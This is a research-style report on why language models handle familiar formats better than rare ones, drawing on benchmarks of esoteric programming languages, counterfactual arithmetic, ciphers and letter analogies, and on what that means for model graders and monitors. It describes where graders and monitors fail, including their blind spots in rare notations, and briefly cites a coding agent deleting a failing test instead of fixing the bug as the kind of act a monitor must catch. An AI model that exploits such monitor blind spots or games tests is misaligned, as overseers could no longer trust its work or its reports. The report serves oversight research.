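# Why language models handle some formats better than others, and what that means for using them as graders and monitors

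## What it means to be competent in one format and not in another

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. How well a model does a task depends partly on the task's surface format, meaning its notation, language, layout or wording rather than its content. For example, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short programming exercises, such as adding two integers or checking that brackets balance. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In five rare programming languages, the best score on the same exercises was 11.2%, by a model that could see error messages and revise each program up to five times.

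Some models do better in unfamiliar programming languages when they have a full coding workspace. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents files, a command line and unlimited trial runs. The best agent solved 99.7% of the problems in four of these languages, and the weakest solved 11.3%.

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers and monitor their behavior. If a grader or monitor is reliable only in formats that were common in its training data, its errors will be concentrated in less common formats, and tests that use only common formats will not reveal them.

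### How a model comes to favour some formats

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It first learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. When it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The network learns even the rules of addition from examples, and some formats appear far more often than others in those examples. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that the familiar digits 0 to 9 made up 72.4% of all digits in samples from four large training collections, while Khmer digits made up 0.7%. A task's default format is the form in which it most often appears in text, which is base 10 for arithmetic and usually Python for short programs.

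The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two waves. From about 2022, rewards based on human feedback turned raw text predictors into useful assistants, and from 2024 reinforcement learning taught models to reason step by step. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes several answers to one problem, each answer gets 1 or 0, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so training favours those two and discourages the other six. If the check wrongly fails one of the two because of how it is written, the average falls to 0.125, and training discourages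 that correct answer, with its score of 0, exactly as it discourages the wrong ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to favour common formats in reinforcement learning. Sharma and Chopra point out that developers gain almost nothing commercially by including a language that nobody uses at work.

Format matters even before the model starts to compute, because a tokenizer first cuts the text into the chunks, or tokens, that the model works on. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts 922,436.38 into five tokens, but it cuts the same number with Indian grouping, 9,22,436.38, into seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a separate token for every digit. In a statistical model of their results, Reddy and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be lower when numbers took more tokens per digit, even after they controlled for the script the digits were written in. They treat tokenization as one cause among several.

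Step-by-step reasoning can reduce these effects, because it lets a model convert an unfamiliar format into a familiar one, do the work there and convert back. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model did this. Claude Sonnet 5 was told to reply with only a count, written in one of several forms. When the form was a plain integer, it complied in 159 of 160 replies. For three less common forms, including English words and spaced digits, it gave the answer alone in 40, 19 and 12 of 160 replies each. In the rest, it wrote the ordinary integer first and then converted it.

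Tools extend this approach. When they had an interpreter, the strongest agents in the workspace study often wrote Python programs that output code in the rare language. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the exercises in Brainfuck, a language of eight one-character commands, with only documentation, and 98.8% with a workspace. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone could do with enough time and room to revise, and performance, which is what they do under the conditions of the test. The low score measures performance without tools. It may still be the relevant score for oversight, since a grader that reads an answer and replies with one word has no workspace either.

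### Graders, monitors and their two errors

A grader is a language model that scores or accepts answers; many papers call it a judge. In a typical example from *Sherpa* (2026), a study of models as teachers, the grader receives a mathematics task, a reference answer and a student's answer. It must ignore superficial differences in notation and return a single field, "correct", set to true or false. Other graders get no reference answer, and *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that they must in effect solve the problem themselves. A reward model is a grader trained to give numerical scores, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs.

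A monitor is a language model that reads another system's reasoning or actions and flags problems, such as a coding agent deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. In this report, "overseer" means either a grader or a monitor.

Much automatic scoring uses no language model. An answer checker, for example, is an ordinary program that compares an answer with a reference by fixed rules. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides the job into extracting the final answer from the response, converting it to a standard form, and comparing it with the reference. One common design compares in stages, checking first for identical text, then for numerical equality within a small tolerance, then for algebraic equality.

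Graders and monitors can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means passing something wrong, and false rejection means failing something right. For a monitor, missing a harmful action is a false acceptance, and flagging a harmless one is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that fail. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, while a language-model grader passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones.

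With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward for a right answer exceeds the average for a wrong one by

1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate).

That comes to about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the grader. At zero, the verdicts would carry no information about correctness. Model-based scoring doesn't always lean towards acceptance. One reward model in the same survey passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of right ones.

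### Four kinds of change

"The same task in another format" can mean several things, and they call for different tests.

| What changes | Example | Does the correct answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9 | No |
| The notation | 12, twelve, XII | Yes |
| The wording or layout | "What is 7 plus 5?" and "Add 5 to 7" | Yes |
| The form of the verdict | "correct", "true", "5 out of 5" | Yes: the answer deserves the same verdict |

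A counterfactual variant is a task with one of its usual rules changed. Wu and colleagues write the correct answer as $f_w(x)$, where $f$ is the task, $x$ the input and $w$ the set of background conditions. They keep $f$ and $x$ the same and change $w$. In base 9, for example, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 7 + 2 leaves 0 and carries 1. The method of column addition is the same as in base 10, but the answers differ. Another of their variants is a fictional language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from one instead of zero. Item 4 of the string "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in the fictional language.

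A model that answers "u" may have missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check before the full task, an easy question that shows whether the model has understood the unusual rule. For base 9, they ask which whole number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, and a model that replies 19 is still counting in base 10. The check is limited because, in the fictional programming language, even the easy question requires the model to run a little code.

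The other kinds in the table are meaning-preserving changes, which rewrite the input but leave the correct answer or verdict the same. Whether a change preserves meaning or changes the rules depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the symbols "27 + 62" stay the same but are read in base 9 instead of base 10, the answer changes. If the quantities stay the same, writing them in base 9 changes only the notation. In this example, the quantities are 25 and 56 in base 10, and their sum is still 81, which is written as 100 in base 9. Some apparent rule changes also let a model return to the default. If a logic puzzle replaces every "dogs" with "headphones", a model can swap the word back and solve the familiar version without reasoning about headphones.

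Changing a question's layout can also change its meaning. In much of Europe 4.359 means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but in the United States it means a little over four. Rewriting 4,359 as 4.359 preserves the meaning only if the reader knows which convention applies, and a test that leaves this unclear measures how well the model guesses the convention. Multiple-choice questions need similar care, because moving the right option from B to C changes the letter the model should give, even though the answer itself stays the same.

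Changing the verdict form leaves the answer under review the same but changes how the grader reports on it, for example with a score from one to five instead of yes or no. The forms do not always translate cleanly, since a three out of five becomes a pass or a fail only once someone sets a threshold. The choice of form can matter a good deal. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked graders against human labels in 48 comparisons, each between two rules on a group of answers. With DeepSeek as the grader, systematic errors in five-point scoring biased the result against the difference shown by the human labels in 29 of the 48 comparisons. This happened in only 4 when the grader picked a category of error and a fixed table converted it into a score. With MiniMax M3.1 Flash, it happened in 21 comparisons with five-point scoring and 4 with error categories.

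### Three reasons for failure

A model can score low in an unusual format because it cannot read the format. Reddy and colleagues asked four large models to name the script in which a number was written. The models identified most scripts with little trouble, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 named Osmanya, a script for Somali, correctly in only 7% of cases, and several models confused it with Osage, an unrelated script from North America. A model that cannot read the script fails before it reaches the arithmetic. A model can also score low because it cannot write valid text in the format. In the three rarest programming languages that Sharma and Chopra used, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run.

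In other cases, a model can read a format but cannot work in it. The same four large models converted numbers from 20 scripts into familiar digits with average accuracies between 77% and 92%. When they had to calculate with those numbers, accuracy fell by roughly 66 to 87% relative to ordinary digits. Explicit hints about which script it was did not help. A table matching each unfamiliar digit to an ordinary one helped most, which is consistent with the models often having the knowledge but not applying it unprompted. However, some of the measured drop may come from presentation, because Reddy and colleagues used strict scoring that counted right values in the wrong format separately from correct answers.

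Programs show the gap between form and function more directly, because we can test separately whether a program is valid and whether it does the job. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 18 specialised languages, including languages for chip design, database queries and mathematical proofs. On average, 31% of the programs passed the syntax check and only 12% did what the task required. The tasks differed from language to language, so part of the shortfall reflects hard problems rather than unfamiliar notation. *EsoLang-Bench* avoids this difficulty by using the same 80 exercises in every language.

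The remaining possibility is that the model answered correctly and the scoring was wrong. Xin tested this by rewriting reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four widely used configurations of answer checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation were the main cause of failure, accounting for 93% of failures under one library's default settings, and a final full stop could be enough to get a correct answer rejected. These percentages do not translate directly into lost benchmark points, because the rewrites do not occur at equal rates in real model output. But checkers also reject correct answers in real output. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that found 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because they used a different language, layout or notation from the reference.

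Fixed rules can also be too lenient. One of Xin's checkers allowed a deviation of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. People often choose a rule knowing its drawbacks. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) counts 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as the same answer on a set of school word problems. On a set of competition problems, however, its rule treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and the paper acknowledges that this may mislabel equivalent forms.

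Using a language model instead of fixed rules does not remove the problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a language model grading against reference answers was too strict on 66 of 624 answers and too lenient on 5, mostly because the references were incomplete.

When the format is part of the task, a badly formatted answer is a failure. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, three smaller models had to write a count as four digits separated by spaces, and for counts of ten or more they produced strings like "0 0 0 11". A reader can tell that this means 11, but a program that expects four single digits can't use it.

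A language-model grader can fail for the same reasons as the model it grades. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, twelve, in Khmer digits. The grader may not recognise the digits, or may make a mistake when comparing them with the reference. Either way, it marks the first model's answer wrong, and only someone who reads the answer can tell that the mistake was the grader's.

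## Changed rules: accuracy follows how common the variant is

Much of the research on changed rules starts from a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues, who took 11 familiar tasks, changed one rule in each and measured how much worse language models did. Developers have long since replaced the four models in the study (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2), so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But later researchers have kept testing, on newer models, the explanation that accuracy depends on how common the variant is.

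### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

When a rule changes without making the task harder, a model that has learned the task itself should do about as well as before, but one that has learned particular answers, or a procedure that works only under the usual conditions, should do worse.

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 9, the right-hand column (7 + 2) and the left-hand column (2 + 6 plus the carried 1) each total nine, so each leaves 0 and carries 1. A model that falls back on base 10 will answer 89, which is not a valid base-9 number because base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. Outside base 10, they chose only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers, so a model that always fell back on base 10 would score zero.

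GPT-4 scored 23.4% in base 9 when it answered directly and 38.6% when prompted to think step by step. In base 10, it scored 100% and 98.2%, respectively. The table covers all 11 tasks and shows step-by-step scores for each except program writing, which GPT-4 did without step-by-step reasoning. For tasks with several changed versions, the table shows the range of scores.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version (%) | Changed version (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
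|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at one | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | List positions start at one | 82.5 | 40.5 | Same check |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
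| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions swapped or rotated | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing an object with code | Object flipped or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87.0–99.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Five altered tunings | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Recalling a note from a famous tune | Keys other than C major | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
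| Completing a set in a card game | One matching rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The comprehension checks suggest that GPT-4 usually understood the new rule. In the chess task, it always named the right starting squares for the swapped pieces, yet it judged openings correctly only 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The arithmetic check is easier to misread, because a model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still score 50%. Half of the 200 questions asked what follows a number ending in the highest digit, such as 18 in base 9. The other half asked what follows a number ending in 0, which has the same answer in base 10. Claude and PaLM-2 scored 47.5% and 53.5% in base 9, so they may not have understood the rule at all. GPT-4 scored 90%, but a model could reach that while failing one carry in five. That would explain only part of its trouble with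 addition, because a model that failed carries at that rate in each of two columns would still get about 64% of the sums right, well above GPT-4's 38.6%.

Accuracy fell less when the changed version was more common. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 9 and 11 have few uses. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 38.4% in base 11 and 23.4% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, so distance from base 10 doesn't explain their lower scores.

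The compass task had a similar pattern. GPT-4 placed every object correctly in 71% of cases when north and south were swapped, and in at most 24% under any other change. Wu and colleagues point out that some plotting libraries draw the vertical axis upside down, so this variant was probably in the code the models were trained on. PaLM-2 did better with the swap (95%) than with the usual directions (84%). The guitar evidence is weaker. GPT-4's best altered tuning was drop-D, a popular alternative, but it beat the next best by only two chords out of 120.

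### How much of the skill carries over

GPT-4 was doing more than reciting base-10 sums, since recitation alone would have scored zero. Worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on base-9 sums from 38.6% with no examples to 79.7% with four and 88.4% with 16. With 16 examples, it scored 99.9% in base 8, level with base 10, but only 86.9% to 88.7% in bases 9, 11 and 16, where the gains were levelling off.

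Models that did better on the usual version of a task also generally did better on the changed version, so an ordinary benchmark score is some guide to performance on unusual versions. In the compass task, though, GPT-4 had the best score of the four models with the usual directions and often the worst with changed ones. Scores on both versions were also lower when the card game was made harder. In that game, three cards form a set if they are all alike or all different in each of four attributes, and the changed rule required a mixture in one attribute. When GPT-4 had two of the cards and needed the third, it scored 100% under the usual rule and 61% under the changed one. When it had to find all three, it scored 15% and 3%.

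Wu and colleagues also see signs of memorisation in longer sums. Between two-digit and four-digit addition, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They reason that memorised answers should stay accurate as sums get longer, while calculated ones should not. But longer sums also have more columns in which to make an error. If each column fails independently at the same rate, four-digit accuracy should be about the square of two-digit accuracy. That predicts 14.9% for base 9, very close to GPT-4's score, and 96.4% for base 10, well above it. Base 16 accuracy also fell much further than predicted, from 74.0% to 9.1%. The results for longer sums therefore don't clearly separate memorisation from accumulated error.

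### Measuring how common a task is

Dividing tasks into usual and unusual versions is crude, because some tasks have no usual version and some unusual versions are much rarer than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead estimated how often several tasks appear in text. They reasoned that, because a model first learns by predicting text, its accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct output is as text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should not matter.

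In a letter-shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves each letter back. A shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". These ciphers make a good test because all 25 possible shifts need the same operations, but people use some much more often than others. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea. Researchers have since also used these ciphers to test reward models.

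McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift a message's cipher used and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. No shift other than 1, 3 and 13 reached 3%.

The study compared seven pairs of tasks, counting encoding and decoding separately. GPT-4 did better on the common version in every pair. The table below shows five of the pairs, with a control in the last row.

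| Task | Common version | GPT-4 (%) | Rare version | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a letter-shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 51 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Encoding a sentence in a play language | Pig Latin, which adds "ay" | 39 | An invented version, which adds "uv" | 13 |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters | 76 | From second letters | 3 |
| Applying a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
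| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 32 |
| Sorting numbers (control) | Descending order | 80 | Ascending order | 82 |

The sorting results are the most persuasive. In C4, a large public collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order outnumber those of reverse alphabetical order by about 150 to 1, and GPT-4's accuracy on the two tasks differed by 48 percentage points. For numbers, mentions of descending order outnumber those of ascending order by only about 1.5 to 1, and accuracy hardly differed. If reversing an order were hard in itself, accuracy should also have been lower on one of the two number tasks.

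The formula pair is weaker evidence. The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so GPT-4 may have seen many of the answers in weather reports and travel writing. Its higher accuracy on that formula could come from remembering pairs of temperatures rather than from multiplying better.

Even small differences in frequency affected accuracy. Speakers of Pig Latin move a word's opening consonants to the end and add "ay", but they disagree about words that begin with a vowel. They may add "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay", and these variants appeared 68, 46, 26 and 8 times in another large text collection. GPT-4's encoding accuracy fell with frequency, from 42% to 23%, although the variants differ by at most one letter, and only in some words. Decoding accuracy did not vary significantly, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than writing one.

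GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 know how words are spelled, even though they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. McCoy and colleagues tested both models' spelling on 1,000 words that each formed a single token. GPT-4 got 99.9% right and GPT-3.5 got 99.8%, so ignorance of spelling cannot explain their failures with ciphers or acronyms.

Frequency did not fully predict accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common cipher in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the kind of text may matter, since shifts of 1 and 3 mostly appear in explanations of how ciphers work, while a shift of 13 mostly appears in forum posts. They also had to use public text collections in place of OpenAI's training data. Their counts therefore support a link between frequency and accuracy but don't establish the exact relationship.

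### Wrong answers that look likely

The second prediction is about the answer rather than the task. McCoy and colleagues took sentences from news articles and made improbable versions by replacing some words with less likely ones and shuffling the result. When GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had been shifted by 13, its accuracy was 51% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was improbable. When it reversed lists of words, its accuracy was 97% for ordinary sentences and 53% for improbable ones.

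They explain this with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text. Only one sentence fits a ciphered message, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the right sentence gets a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.01. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times more likely as text, the product of its two factors is about 11 times larger, and the model will output it. This argument describes the problem a model has to solve, and the network need not carry out this calculation internally.

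The resulting errors can be fluent. In one example with a shift of 12, the message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." An overseer judging this output by how natural it sounds would have no reason to reject it.

The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences with a shift of 13, it got 21% of ordinary sentences right and 11% of improbable ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test did not differ significantly between the two kinds of sentence.

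### What a reasoning model changed

In most of these experiments, the model had to answer straight away. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of them with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks disappeared. For acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

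Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In one, all the words in a list began with the letter i, so sorting depended on later letters, and the model did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. The other used less probable answers in the cipher task. The model had decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but it did worse with a shift of 12 when the answer was less probable. The probability of the answer still had a large effect by itself, with accuracy across the cipher examples ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

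OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. On ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare version, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. The other three pairs showed almost no difference in length. A rare task can therefore require more reasoning without lowering accuracy, as long as the model is allowed enough tokens. If its reasoning is later limited, for example to make a monitor cheaper to run, errors could return on rare tasks first. McCoy and colleagues did not test such limits.

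### Does failing a variant mean having no general skill?

A model may fail at addition in base 9 because the variant is harder in itself, not because the model learned to add only in base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit to reason about and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may likewise need an extra step, first recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it. The pairs in *Embers of Autoregression* are better matched, particularly the ciphers, where a shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3.

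People also find unfamiliar versions harder. Wu and colleagues expected people to cope if they had enough time, but did not test this, so their study cannot show whether the models' accuracy dropped more than people's would. A dispute over letter puzzles led to direct comparisons between people and models.

The dispute began when *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3 could solve analogies without examples or special training. One kind of problem shows the string "a b c d" changing to "a b c e" and asks how "i j k l" should change. Most people answer "i j k m". On most types of these problems, GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates.

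Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), suspected that GPT-3 had relied on similar puzzles in its training data. When they shuffled the alphabet and widened the steps between letters, GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly all problem types. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places in the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. Every prompt included the full new alphabet.

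On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, while GPT-3 averaged 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. As the alphabets became stranger, people's accuracy stayed roughly level while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems. When a problem required one further change, such as mapping letters onto numbers, people averaged 35.8%, and they too did much worse with symbols. When it required three further changes, people and models both did poorly on every alphabet, so those results show little about the effect of changing the alphabet.

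Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the failures came from counting. To solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, they argued, a model has to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. In one problem, the alphabet began "x y l k w b f z t", and the example moved the last letter of a string forward by two places. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, found the two-place step and correctly turned "k w b f" into "k w b t". With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the human participants, but without code it did significantly worse. A new shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same result, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised the published puzzles. People also did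 worse when the steps were two places wide.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver needs to know which letter comes next in the list, not that it is the 21st letter. In the comprehension checks for shuffled alphabets, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter 97% of the time when letters had moved. Lewis and Mitchell also noted that code helped less when the puzzle was to sort a string or repair a sequence.

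The code experiment is also hard to interpret because it changed two things at once. The prompt for GPT-4 without code told it to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The improvement could therefore come from the reasoning, the code or both. Webb and colleagues' account does get some support from ten problems that involved extending a sequence in two-place steps. GPT-4 with code got nine of them wrong, and in those nine it had assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it.

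The two sides disagree mainly about which conditions reveal the skill. Lewis and Mitchell tested whether a model could find the analogy from a simple prompt, as people do, and GPT-4 often failed. Webb and colleagues tested whether it could solve the problem with help counting, and found that it often could. The relevant result for predicting how a model will behave in use is the one obtained under the same conditions.

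Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on number puzzles, each a three-by-three grid with a pattern and one empty cell. Replacing the digits with other symbols only lowered its score from 81.0% to 79.2%, so rare symbols don't always reduce accuracy much. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right-hand corner lowered the score to 47.7%, although GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine positions of a simple grid. People scored 71.5% on the original puzzles and 77.1% with the cell moved. A likely reason for GPT-4's drop is that when the empty cell is in the bottom right-hand corner, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. When the cell is elsewhere, the model also has to use what comes after it.

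Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that models have some general skills. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) describes a three-stage process in language models. Components in the early layers turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to each other. Components in the middle layers continue the pattern among those variables, and components in later layers look up which token the predicted variable stands for. A process like this could work on any alphabet, but a model that has it may still give the wrong answer if a more familiar pattern overrides it or a step such as finding the next letter fails.

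### Changed arithmetic in newer models

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models up to GPT-5 on calculations from a well-known set of school word problems, with nine changes to the rules of arithmetic. Under one, the result becomes negative, so 123 + 10 gives −133. Under another, the digits of every number are reversed, so the same sum becomes 321 + 1, which is 322, and reversing that gives the final answer, 223. A program generates new problems for each test, so models cannot have memorised the answers. The study used five sets of 405 problems.

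Models received a description of the new rule, examples to infer it from, or neither. With neither, they scored at most about 20%, because the ordinary answer is also right for about a fifth of the problems. The table shows how much a description helped.

| Model | Rule stated, no examples (%) | 512 examples, rule not stated (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.5 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
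| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |

For most models, one sentence of explanation helped more than 512 examples. GPT-5 was the exception, and it gained almost 13 points when it had both. Some of that gain may have come from the examples clearing up ambiguity in the descriptions. For instance, a statement that two digits "were exchanged" does not specify whether the exchange applies before the calculation, after it or both. If unclear descriptions were part of the problem, GPT-5's score of 83.7% understates its ability to follow a clearly stated rule. O'Brien and colleagues did not test people, who might have misunderstood the same descriptions.

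The most detailed evidence that models revert to standard mathematics comes from Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model. When it had to infer the new rule, many of its early errors were the standard answers. As it saw more examples, it gave fewer standard answers and more correct ones, but also more answers that were wrong under both rules, because it had started applying the new rule incorrectly. For swapped digits and reversed digits, it still often gave the standard answer after 512 examples.

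More training in ordinary mathematics made Qwen2.5 7B less adaptable. With 64 examples, the general version scored 34.7%, while the version specialised for mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the new rules. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the general version on examples of the changed rules. Accuracy on new problems rose by 55.1 points for the rule that turns results negative but fell by 21.4 points for the rule that swaps digits. When they trained the model on eight of the rules and tested it on the ninth, it usually improved little or got worse.

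GPT-5's results suggest that a strong reasoning model can follow most changed rules once someone explains them. But explanations help less with some rare formats than with others. In the workspace study by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, GPT-5.4, a later model, failed nearly all the Brainfuck exercises when it had only the documentation. Those exercises are longer than a single sum, but Brainfuck's commands are no harder to state than the rules of base-9 addition.

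## The same problem in an unfamiliar notation

Changing a problem's notation doesn't change its answer, so a model's score in the usual notation shows whether it can solve the problem at all. The models that Sharma and Chopra tested on programming exercises clearly could. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 solved 79 of the 80 exercises in Python but none of them in Brainfuck in the main runs.

### Eighty exercises in five rare languages

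The exercises range from printing "Hello World" to working out who survives an elimination game, with 20 at each of four difficulty levels. A program must pass six hidden tests by matching the expected output character for character. In principle, any problem solvable in Python can also be solved in each of the five rare languages. Every prompt included a description of the language.

| Language | What a program consists of | Projects on GitHub | Best score, description only (%) | Best score, with revisions (%) |
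|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer follows in four directions | 86 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | Dialogue laid out as a play | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

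On GitHub, 684,596 projects are labeled Python. In the last column, models could see error messages and revise their programs.

Some Brainfuck programs are very short. The two programs below both read a line of text and print it back, the first in Python and the second in Brainfuck.

```
print(input())
```

```
,[.,]
```

Each memory cell in Brainfuck holds a number from 0 to 255. The first comma reads one character into the current cell. The brackets mark a loop that repeats until the cell holds 0. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the comma reads the next one. When the input runs out, the comma stores 0 and the loop ends.

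Adding two whole numbers is much harder. The loop `[-<+>]` adds the current cell to the one on its left by subtracting 1 from the current cell and adding 1 to the other until the current cell reaches 0. But the input to the exercise is text, such as "-50 -25", and the digit 5 arrives as its character code, 53. The program has to convert each digit, keep track of the signs, handle totals above 255 (the most a cell can hold), and turn the result back into characters.

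In the rare languages, the models solved only exercises from the easiest level. Bad luck does not explain the low scores, because even with eight attempts at each Befunge-98 exercise, GPT-5.4 solved only 8.8%, compared with 5.0% with one attempt. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the average score by at most 0.8 points, but this result is hard to interpret. Sharma and Chopra write that the examples did not reveal solutions to test exercises, yet they list three of the 80 exercises as the examples for each language. If the list is right, a model could have scored 3.8% by copying the example solutions, and most scores were lower than that.

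Sharma and Chopra also tried adding a critic, a model that read the failing program and its test results and explained in words what was wrong. No model did better in any language with the critic's advice than with the raw error messages. This is a reason to be cautious about using a model to review work in a rare notation, although the critic may sometimes have been right and the programming model unable to act on its advice.

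GPT-5.4 failed in two main ways. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, it had not learned the syntax, and most of its programs were not valid code. Its Shakespeare characters spoke before entering the stage, and its Whitespace programs contained visible text even when the prompt forbade it. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of its programs were invalid, but 35–60% ran and gave the wrong output. It usually chose a suitable algorithm but mistranslated it, for example by moving one memory cell too far.

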